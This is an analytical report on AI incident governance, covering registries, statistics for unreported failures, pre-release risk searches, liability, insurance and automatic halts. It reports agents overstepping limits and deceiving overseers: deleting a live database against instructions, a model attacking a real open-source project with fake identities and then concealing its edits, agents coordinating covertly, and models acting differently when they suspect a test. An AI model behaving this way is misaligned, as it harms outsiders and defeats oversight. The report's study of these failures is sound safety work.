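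Incident reports can expose a whole area of failure that testers have overlooked, even if nobody can say how common those failures are. In 92 of the registry's records, an agent or another autonomous system failed without any attacker, for instance by running destructive commands or publishing something nobody had asked it to publish. In one case, from July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests in which an attacker always plants an instruction for the agent to find. A developer whose agent passed every test would have learned nothing about failures that happen without an attacker.

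The registry is much less suitable for measuring risk. Among generative systems that acted, 54% of the records for fully autonomous ones involved real harm, against 8% for those that needed approval for important steps. This difference mostly reflects who reported what, so it is not good evidence for tiered authorisation. Of the 25 records in the approval group, 23 came from researchers who had found or demonstrated a weakness, usually before it hurt anyone. Only 26 of the 59 records in the autonomous group came from researchers. Kumar and colleagues make the same point and warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or the effect of controls. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on whether a safeguard worked.

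One website also supplied 75 of the 336 records about generative systems that acted, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Without them, the share of records with real harm would have been 31% instead of 24%, even though no agent would have behaved differently.

### Disputed categories

Comparing incident reports requires people to agree on which ones are alike. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children and measured agreement between coders on a random sample of 150. The coders agreed acceptably about the harm but only moderately about how the system had failed. This makes new hazards harder to find, because the way a system failed is what would distinguish a new failure from an old one.

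Even separating events from possible events can be difficult. In August 2026, the OECD's incident monitor processed an article about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises the resulting cybersecurity breaches. Yet it classifies the story as a "hazard" instead of an "incident", on the grounds that it describes no realised harm, so a count of incidents alone would leave it out.

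Categories can also go out of date. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that if incidents were sorted by technology, using categories written before the transformer (the design behind today's language models), most would now fall under "other". But if the people who maintain the categories keep revising them, they can no longer compare one year with the next. Medical classifications have a milder version of this problem, because diseases change more slowly than software.

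Another difficulty is that one incident may belong in several categories. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) judge in *The CASE Framework* that 82% of the documented agent failures they studied crossed several levels, such as the individual agent, the group of agents and the people supervising them. OpenAI's breach did too. An analyst who had to choose one cause could reasonably have filed it under reward hacking, a software flaw or a mistake by the on-call staff, and each choice would have led to a different repair.

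METR avoids some of these arguments by rating incidents on two scales. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that one scale measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and the other what it did to hide its actions. Any unfamiliar incident can be rated on such scales, so nobody has to invent a category for it first. But the scales suit agents that do too much. The teams of agents that missed sepsis cases because each agent left the problem to the others would score low on both.

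### Why counting transfers badly to AI

Suppose an agent fails in a particular way once in every 100,000 tasks and handles 50,000 tasks a day. If people report 6% of the failures, as with drugs, a regulator will receive one report about every 33 days. Drug regulators often want at least three reports before they take a ratio seriously, which would take 100 days. By then the developer may well have replaced the model. A drug is the same molecule ten years after its release, so analysts can pool old and new reports. With AI, pooling reports on several versions may hide a change between them, while separating the versions leaves very few reports on each.

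There may also be nobody who can collect the reports. People can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where the developer can't observe failures. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore want reporting duties to cover the whole chain of companies involved in deployment. They add that AI incident reports have no common standards. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

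Lessons from a single case should transfer better between AI agents than between patients, because copies of a model are identical. A failure in one copy can be evidence about thousands of others, so one detailed account can be very useful, as OpenAI's July disclosure was to Anthropic.

People who come across an agent's behaviour by chance could also report it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI services in the cloud in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. The moderator who deleted agents' messages from a German wiki in June had no obvious place to report them, and might not have done so anyway because spam is so common. But a neutral body that received similar reports from several websites could have started asking questions weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

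### Finding out why an agent did it

The same action can call for different remedies depending on its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way round the filter. A database entry that reads "agent deleted monitoring code" does not show which of these causes was responsible.

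On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR called for deeper investigations of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones.

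Some of its questions concern the event, such as which safeguards were active and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators should also ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would address that cause. To answer these questions, they would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar events. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour goes away. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, whereas its own inquiry at OpenAI had six days.

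*Model Incrimination* tried a less resource-intensive method in six simulated settings where models behave worryingly. The researchers read a model's written reasoning to form hypotheses about its motives, then changed the setting to test them. For instance, if a model seems to have deleted a file to save space, researchers could give it plenty of space and see whether it still deletes the file. They had no independent way to know the true motive, so they relied on agreement among several experiments. Anthropic's replays of its own incidents worked similarly.

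Drug investigators lack this ability to repeat an event with one detail changed, but an AI system, unlike a patient's body, may try to mislead investigators. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that science has no reliable method of minimising the problem. According to its *Updates*, METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that the tools for observing them should count as critical to security.

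### Estimating what nobody has reported

Statistics can provide limited information about failures that are missing from a collection. The simplest method compares two databases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared two public collections of AI incidents, one with 2,249 records and the other with 1,505. It found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in the larger collection and 16 in the smaller, but only six appeared in both.

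So the smaller database contained six of the larger one's 20 incidents, or 30%. If it contains 30% of all such incidents, its 16 imply a total of about 53 (16/0.3). The two databases contain 30 different incidents between them, which leaves about 23 that are in neither. This assumes that being in one database makes an incident no more likely to be in the other. But both follow the news, so they tend to include the same prominent events, and the true total is probably higher. Differences in wording could instead make the estimate too high, because the same incident may have "agent" in its title in only one database. Above all, the method cannot count incidents that never become public.

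Good–Turing estimation addresses a question closer to unidentified risks, which is how likely the next report is to describe a *type* of failure that nobody has reported before. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It needs only the number of reports, N, and the number of types that appear exactly once, n_1:

chance that the next report is a new type ≈ n_1 / N

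If a regulator has 200 reports, and 30 of them are each the only one of their type, the chance that the next report will be of a new type is about 30/200, or 15%. This is because, if the regulator set aside each report in turn and looked for its type among the other 199, 30 of the reports would have no match. The next report should be of a new type about as often.

With only 200 reports, the estimate is rough. If ten other types appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 8% to 22%. The method also assumes that reports are independent and that the mix of failures stays the same. A new model with new tools changes the mix and would probably make new types of failure more common than estimated. If ten customers report the same outage, their reports are not independent, unless somebody merges them.

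The result depends even more on how finely the regulator sorts the reports. If an analyst puts all 30 unusual reports into one category called "other", no type appears only once and the estimate falls to zero. If the analyst treats every small difference as a new type, the estimate rises to 100%. The collection of incidents involving children used broad categories of harm, and only one of its 1,331 cases was classed as damage to reputation. If that was the only category with a single case, the Good–Turing estimate would be a less than 0.1% chance that the next incident involves a new kind of harm. That may be accurate for such broad categories, but the estimate doesn't cover new ways of causing the same harms.

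A regulator also cannot tell from the 15% how many types remain. It could consist of one fairly common failure that has so far gone unreported by luck, or of a thousand rare ones. The figure is probably most useful to a regulator when tracked over time. If the share of new types stays at 15% as reports accumulate, with the categories unchanged, the regulator should not assume that its list of known failures is nearly complete.

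### No events in 141,006 runs

Companies often search a large number of records for one kind of failure and find none. The "rule of three" then gives an upper limit on how common that failure could still be. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/n, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

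If a company found no case of a particular failure in 141,006 runs, the size of Anthropic's first search, the upper limit on its rate would be 3/141,006, or about 2.1 × 10^−5. (Anthropic did find incidents, and it missed another.) At a million runs a day, that limit allows about 21 failures a day. To bring it down to one a day, the company would need three million runs without a failure.

The calculation makes several assumptions, and real searches rarely meet them all:

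- **The search finds every failure.** If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to about 43 a day.
- **The runs are independent.** Many test runs repeat the same task. If the 141,006 runs covered only 1,000 different tasks and each task either always failed or never did, the company would really have 1,000 observations. The limit would then be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day.
- **Future runs resemble past ones.** A search of hacking tests says little about an agent that fills in forms.

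The rule also requires the company to say what it looked for. The company can use it to set an upper limit on how often unauthorised internet access happens, whatever the cause, but not on how often "anything we have not thought of" happens, because nobody can search for that. Good–Turing does cover types of failure that nobody has named, but only those that somebody would eventually notice and report.

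Neither estimate measures severity. The formula gives 21 failures a day whether each costs $10 or $10 million, so the company's daily loss could be about $210 or $210 million. Similarly, a 15% chance of a new type of failure could be the chance of a new kind of typing error or of something much more serious.

A near miss and a disaster can even be the same type of event. United's crew misread the approach six weeks before TWA's crew misread it in the same place and crashed. Until the crash, the record would have contained one event and no deaths. Aviation analysts therefore consider what could have happened, and can send an alert based on a single report.

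## Searching for unlisted risks before release

Even an alert based on a single report can come only after something has gone wrong once. Developers can also look for new failures before they release a model, and several sets of rules call for them to look for risks that the rules do not name.

### What the rules ask for

The most detailed request for a search for unlisted risks is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary companion to the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Under Measure 2.1, they must also list "risks that could stem from the model and be systemic", whether or not the code names them. They start from broad types, such as risks to public health or fundamental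 rights, analyse the nature and sources of each risk, and decide which are systemic. Measure 2.2 then requires them to write scenarios for every risk they identified.

Most of the information used in this process is already known to somebody. Signatories must consider serious incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office, and the code suggests gathering more from web searches, literature reviews and incident databases. A developer that did all this in September 2026 would have read about agents leaving notes in a package store, but one that did it in April would have found no such reports. To find a risk that nobody has identified, a developer has to experiment with the model. METR's (2025) sample framework, which is based largely on the code, calls for open-ended testing "to discover unexpected behaviors and properties".

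The American standards institute NIST covers the same topic more briefly in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. It asks organisations to regularly identify and track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks" (Measure 3.1) and to follow procedures for responding to "a previously unknown risk when it is identified" (Manage 2.3). The second request is easier to meet, because a company can decide who may halt an agent without knowing in advance what the risk will be.

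OpenAI's policy has become less explicit about unknown risks. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk, acknowledged that the list was almost certainly incomplete, and promised a continual process for identifying "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk". The second version, from April 2025, instead sets five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) used this version when it compared companies' frameworks with Measure 2.1 that November.

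One criterion is that the risk must be measurable. That makes sense for a policy that ties safeguards to test results, but nobody can measure a risk before identifying it. OpenAI places some less developed concerns in "research categories", which include long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. The Hugging Face breach arguably involved both, so OpenAI had already described the risk in general terms but had not set a threshold that would have forced it to act.

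### Known and unknown driving scenarios

None of these documents explains in much detail how to search. Makers of automated cars have had to work on this problem because a car can crash even when every part works as designed. For example, the software may treat an overturned white lorry as bright sky. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards of this kind. It sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

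| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car stops | Low sun blinds the camera |
| **Unknown** | An odd situation that the car happens to handle safely | An odd situation that leads to a crash |

The aim is to make both hazardous groups small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. In outline, the team works as follows:

1. It specifies what the car should do, on which roads and in what weather.
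2. It works out which behaviour could hurt someone, such as braking too late, and decides how much risk is acceptable.
3. It looks for weaknesses in the design and for conditions that could trigger them, such as low sun.
4. It improves the design or restricts where the car may drive, and tests the known hazardous scenarios.
5. It searches for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance with long test drives and randomised simulations.
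6. It decides whether to release the car, and keeps monitoring cars on the road afterwards.

When a test drive reveals a new hazardous scenario, the team moves it from the unknown row to the known row and returns to step 4. The team can also shrink the unknown hazardous group without identifying any of the scenarios in it, for example by keeping the car out of snow.

By the rule of three, a team that wants 95% confidence that unknown hazards arise less than once in 10 million kilometres would need to drive 30 million kilometres without meeting one. A major software update would put much of that evidence in doubt.

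The method suits a refund agent better than a general-purpose one. The shop can specify its agent's tools and customers, much as a car maker specifies roads and weather, but the developer of a general-purpose agent doesn't know what customers will connect the agent to. Hazards are also harder to recognise in agents than in cars. A crash is obviously bad, but a tester who found an agent's note about a missing file might well have ignored it.

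### Working backwards from losses

Analysts who use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begin by listing the outcomes they want to avoid. They treat an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when every component is working. With many older methods, analysts look instead for components that might break.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company, which they pieced together from developers' public documents. One line of their analysis runs through the four steps like this:

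1. **Losses and hazards.** One of six losses is that people lose control of the company's infrastructure or code. One of eight hazards that could lead there is that the safeguards do not match the model's real capabilities or autonomy.
2. **Control structure.** The analysts draw who can give orders to whom and what feedback comes back. A safety team and a software engineer can both shut the agent down, and the agent changes the company's code.
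3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each order, the analysts ask whether harm could follow from not giving it, from giving it, from giving it too early or too late, or from applying it for too short or too long a time. The safety team might, for example, order a shutdown only after the agent has produced something harmful.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analysts ask how that could happen. The team may have seen the problem but had to follow a slow procedure, or the warning may have been stuck in a queue.

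The analysts never need to know what the harmful output will be. The late shutdown also proved realistic. On July 19, a month after the paper appeared, OpenAI's responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alarm. In Carlucci and colleagues' imaginary company, a person sees a flagged case about 30 minutes after the agent finishes. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take almost 150 actions in those 30 minutes.

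The match is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had a language model generate about 250 loss scenarios and condensed them into some 30 general types, and most incidents will fit somewhere on a list that long. They did not rank the scenarios, saying this would require operating data that developers do not publish, so a company would still have to decide which to work on first.

The drawing in step 2 also limits what the analysts can find. This drawing had a single agent, so step 3 could not find agents that leave each other notes. Yet the researchers' description of the company lists, among risks it already recognises, models discovering unmonitored channels and agents communicating to get round restrictions. An analyst who had drawn a second agent might well have found the message board on paper. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would draw different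 structures.

### What Anthropic's tests missed

Anthropic concedes that, in its pre-release testing, it did not anticipate the four incidents in which Claude broke into real systems. It had never tried a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope and that also gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It has since added one and thinks other gaps are likely.

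The earlier tests had caught Claude Fable 5 justifying price-fixing in a simulated business, which it had previously called unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials. Anthropic regards the later incidents as more severe cases of the same two problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. In Aven's terms, the type of problem was known, but Anthropic did not expect it to be so severe.

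Lists of incidents also make pre-release testing look worse to outsiders than it is, because they leave out the failures that testers found and fixed before release.

### The UK test of July 2026

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) came across a failure nobody had planned for while comparing two simulated networks on which AI agents practise hacking. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with the developers' cyber safeguards off and internet access left open so that agents could download tools.

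UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions outside the scope of the test, across ten runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

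Nobody at UK AISI was watching for any of this. Its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The behaviour had begun on July 25, three days before the alert and four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. UK AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. This is the same hazard as in the STPA example, where safeguards do not match the model's capabilities.

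The test worked as a search because the agents were free to do things no tester had thought of. That freedom also exposed a stranger to an attack. UK AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and it ran its follow-up experiments entirely in simulation.

### The replays

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its history into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator generating its tools' responses.

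Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, even with 16 such additions. When the researchers asked it about the situation directly, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. A real operator would also usually put such an order in the instructions, where a model might give it more weight than in a summary.

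The gap between answers and actions makes any search that relies on questioning the model less reliable. A tester who only asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable would often have got a reassuring answer. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said the attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. Only three models showed a clear gap when asked simply whether the maintainer was real.

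Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios, to see whether the behaviour was peculiar to one incident:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
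| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but the output of the newer Claude models also mentioned a possible alignment test much more often than that of Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would persist outside a test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% result is also hard to interpret, because its output described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs.

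Testing an agent in real conditions can hurt people, but a capable model may recognise a simulated test and behave differently.

The design of a test matters as much as its realism. In Anthropic's replica of its PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, while the rates for delivering malicious code in the table were 1% or less. Both tests looked for attacks on outsiders during a hacking exercise, but they used different scenarios and counted different things. A developer free to choose its test could truthfully report either figure.

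This behaviour was a surprise when it was first found, but testing for it is now standard. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a test that the institute ran before OpenAI released the model to the public. The institute found that the model carried out more such attacks than earlier OpenAI models.

### Enforcing a duty to search

Suppose a developer spends a week looking for unlisted risks, finds none, and reports this to the EU's AI Office. The office cannot tell from an empty list whether there was little to find or the developer searched badly. A critic could therefore reasonably object that nobody can enforce a duty to search without a standard for searching well.

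Under the EU's code, signatories will often need to adopt "at least the state of the art". But Carlucci and colleagues point out that no established risk-management standard exists for general-purpose AI, so in practice the state of the art is roughly what the leading developers do. Anthropic's tests may well have matched that practice and still missed the incidents. Under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has been able to demand information, access to models and recalls since August 2, 2026. To use those powers against a developer that searched poorly for risks, the Commission would have to explain what was wrong with the search.

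This is fairly easy only when somebody else has already found the risk, as is also true of a reporting deadline based on what a competent developer would have discovered. For example, a developer that still runs hacking tests without trying an unsolvable one is ignoring a published lesson, and the code includes an explicit instruction to consider incidents involving similar models.

A regulator can check some things that matter even for a risk nobody has identified. It could require an STPA-style analysis and ask who may give each order in it and how long the order takes to work. Carlucci and colleagues want developers to give a designated auditor confidential figures, such as the time from alert to intervention, and to publish summaries. If stopping a test takes five hours, an auditor can recognise the problem without knowing which failure will make the delay matter. A developer could do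 well on these checks and still search for risks without much imagination.

Auditors could also estimate how many flaws a search has missed by planting some of their own, a technique that software testers call error seeding. Suppose an auditor secretly plants 20 flaws in a test version of an agent, and the developer's team finds 15 of them, along with 12 that nobody planted. The team has found 75% of the planted flaws. If the real flaws are as easy to find, the 12 are also 75% of the total, so there are 16 real flaws and four remain undiscovered. But the auditor can plant only flaws that somebody has already thought of. Those are probably easier to find than the rest, so more than four probably remain.

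## Measures that do not depend on knowing the cause

A company can limit the damage from a flaw even if nobody ever finds it, as the online shop does with its $5,000 refund cap. Other measures are also triggered by harm, size or speed rather than by an identified failure. They still depend on someone observing something, and they all have gaps.

| Measure | What somebody must observe | When it acts | What it misses |
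|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The harm, and whose agent caused it | After the harm, though the prospect of paying acts earlier | Harm that exceeds the company's assets, and harm nobody traces |
| Compulsory insurance | Claims, and signs of how risky a company is | Premiums before the harm, payment after it | Risks that insurers exclude or cannot price |
| Spending and rate caps | One quantity, such as dollars or messages per hour | When the quantity reaches the limit | Harm in any other unit, and single ruinous actions |
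| Automatic halts | A sudden change in a quantity | Within seconds or minutes | Slow harm |
| Staged release | Problems among the first users | Before most people have access | Rare failures, and failures that need many users |
| A regulator's power to stop a system | Evidence of danger that reaches officials | When officials decide | Unreported dangers, and copies nobody can recall |

### Paying without fault

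In a negligence case, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a failed machine depends on whether the failure was foreseeable and what precautions the owner took. A company that could not have foreseen a failure may therefore owe nothing. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts have long applied this rule to blasting with explosives.

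The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model strict liability bill for frontier developers. Victims could sue individually or as a group. They would have six years from discovering their injury to do so, which would help with failures that take a long time to surface. The bill would also void contracts that make somebody else cover the developer's losses.

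A developer can't take specific precautions against a harm it has not imagined, but it can take general ones, such as running fewer agents, keeping them off the internet or setting lower caps. Strict liability gives it a reason to do so.

Strict liability laws often make an exception for unforeseeable risks. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states are due to apply from December 9, 2026, covers software. But it normally excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This exception does not cover risks that somebody had already documented, such as those of benzene. The directive also compensates only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face could not claim under it.

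Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants liability to remain based on fault. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that AI companies should pay when they fail to exercise reasonable care, even if they complied with regulation. He wants regulation "in addition to" liability. Under his approach, victims of a failure that no careful company would have foreseen would probably bear the loss themselves.

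Fault is also difficult to assign when several companies contribute to an agent. According to Reed and colleagues, the developer knows the model's limitations but not how customers will use it, while the customer knows the use but may not know the limitations. They would divide responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew and could have prevented. This is fairer than making one company pay for everything, but a court would again have to ask who should have known about the risk. Strict liability is useful for unidentified risks largely because it avoids that question.

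### Proving whose agent did it

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove that the defendant's agent caused the harm. Hugging Face could not sue anyone until it learned whose agents had attacked it. The organisations in Anthropic's three incidents might never have learned whose agents were responsible if Anthropic had deleted its transcripts.

The defendant usually holds the evidence. According to another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), on product liability, developers have practically exclusive access to the design choices, training data, test results and control mechanisms that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. If developers are liable but have no duty to keep logs, they could therefore benefit from keeping few of them.

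In common-law countries, a judge may assume that evidence a party deliberately destroyed would have hurt that party's case. The EU product liability directive lets a court presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. Lawmakers could add a presumption that a developer's agent caused the harm if the developer should have kept a log and did not. This would work even if nobody had described the failure beforehand, but the victim would still need some reason to suspect that particular developer.

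Liability also puts pressure on people and companies, not directly on agents, which have no assets to lose. Kolt argues that the usual ways to control someone who acts on another's behalf, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work well on agents that act at great speed and scale. But he includes liability among his principles for governing them.

### Liability compared with regulation

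The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He found that four things determine whether liability or regulation gives a company better reasons to take care.

Two considerations generally favour liability over regulation. Companies tend to know more than regulators about the risks of their own activities, so it makes sense to let them choose the precautions and make them pay for their mistakes. Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts deal only with cases where somebody has been hurt, while a regulator has to check careful companies too.

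The other two favour regulation. A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, and it may avoid being sued, for example because the harm is spread thinly over many victims or appears years later. Shavell concluded that society should usually combine liability and regulation.

For an unidentified risk, neither the developer nor the regulator starts with the relevant knowledge. The developer still has an advantage, since it can search its own logs and the regulator normally can't. But agents make the problems with liability worse, because a small company can run thousands of them and victims may not know where an agent came from.

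### A $50 billion harm and a $2 billion company

Suppose a company has $2 billion in assets and a yearly 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $50 million a year. But the company can lose at most its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $2 million a year, or 4% of the expected harm, and other people bear the rest.

Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of the disaster and cost $5 million a year. It would save society $25 million a year but the company only $1 million, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. Stricter liability would make no difference, because the company already stands to lose everything.

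The company's incentive to contain a disaster is even weaker. An independent barrier that cut the harm from $50 billion to $5 billion, without making an accident less likely, would be worth $45 million a year to society but nothing to the company, which would be bankrupt either way. This matters for unidentified risks because containment is one of the few precautions that work when nobody knows the cause.

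The chance of escaping a lawsuit reduces the incentive further. If victims could trace the harm to the company only half the time, its expected loss would fall to $1 million a year.

The example assumes that the company's managers care only about expected losses, but many also care about their reputations, their jobs and other people's lives. The largest AI developers are worth far more than $2 billion, although a disaster would probably destroy much of that value just when victims needed compensation.

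### Compulsory insurance

A government can make the company carry insurance, as most governments do with drivers. If the company had to buy $10 billion of cover, it and the insurer would together have $12 billion at stake, and their expected loss would be $12 million a year. Halving the chance of the disaster would then save them $6 million, more than the $5 million it costs. The barrier would save them $7 million, because if the disaster happened, the insurer would pay $5 billion instead of $10 billion and the company would keep its assets.

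Insurance encourages precautions only if the insurer can see them and lowers the premium accordingly. Insurers would therefore want to inspect logs and authorisation limits, much as they inspect sprinklers. They would also have to price failures that nobody has described. Past claims are little help with this, so an insurer may charge far too much or exclude the risk. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies.

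Copies of the same model cause another problem for insurers. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million, and the total will rarely exceed $20 million. If all the shops use the same agent and its failures hit every shop at once, the expected payment is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of having to pay $1 billion. Pooling worked in Frank Knight's example of house fires because one fire usually does not start others.

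The American nuclear industry has dealt with part of this problem since 1957 under the Price–Anderson Act. Each operator must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. This gives them a reason to care about one another's safety. But the Act also caps the industry's total liability, so victims of a large enough accident would depend on Congress for the rest of their compensation.

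### Caps and automatic halts

The damage from a fast failure depends on how quickly it does harm and how long it continues:

harm ≈ harm per minute × minutes until somebody or something stops it

On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began sending millions of unintended stock orders. The firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm's systems had sent 97 automated emails about an error before trading began, and that staff had not acted on them. If the losses built up evenly, at roughly $10 million a minute, a program that cut off trading after a $20 million loss would have acted in about two minutes, without anyone having to read the emails or know about the fault.

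A similar limit, the computing budget, ended the run in Anthropic's January 2026 incident, but it was too high to prevent the intrusion. Anthropic had presumably set it to control costs.

Caps work best when harm grows with something a program can count, such as money, messages, new accounts or passwords read. They do little to prevent a single disastrous action. An agent can delete a company's only customer database with one command, so the company has to control that command through authorisation tiers or keep a backup.

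US stock exchanges introduced automatic trading halts, called circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, though neither halt applies near closing time. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The rules contain nothing about pandemics, but they halted trading four times in March 2020 as Covid-19 spread.

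Even a very short halt can help. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. As prices fell, an automatic mechanism paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover when trading resumed. The pause interrupted the programs that were selling to one another, although human traders could hardly have investigated anything in that time.

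Halts can also make matters worse. On January 4, 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market closed early that day, and on January 7 it closed within half an hour of opening. Many observers blamed traders who rushed to sell before the next halt could stop them. The authorities suspended the circuit breakers after four days.

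A halt might trigger when an agent contacts ten times as many outside addresses as usual. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about five actions before a halt that worked within a minute, compared with about 1,600 in the time OpenAI's responders needed on July 19. The company would have to accept some false alarms and plan how an agent can stop safely halfway through a task. A halt only gives people time to decide whether to restart, and that decision can go wrong, as OpenAI's restart on July 7 shows.

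### Staged release

A developer that releases a system in stages gives it to a few users first and to more if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months in 2019. Software companies routinely send an update to 1% of customers before the rest.

Suppose an agent will eventually handle 50,000 tasks a day. The developer releases it to 1% of customers for a week, so it completes 3,500 tasks. If it fails in one task out of 1,000, it has about a 97% chance of failing at least once that week. If it fails in one out of 100,000, the chance is only about 3%. A second week with 10% of customers would raise the chance of at least one failure over the two weeks to roughly 32%. After full release, the same failure would happen about every two days.

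Staged release is good at revealing common failures early, whatever they are, provided someone notices them. For rare failures, it mainly helps by limiting how many people any early harm affects. It can also miss failures that depend on scale. Ten agents in a trial might never start a message board, and a few petrol stations with new pricing software might not affect prices across the whole market.

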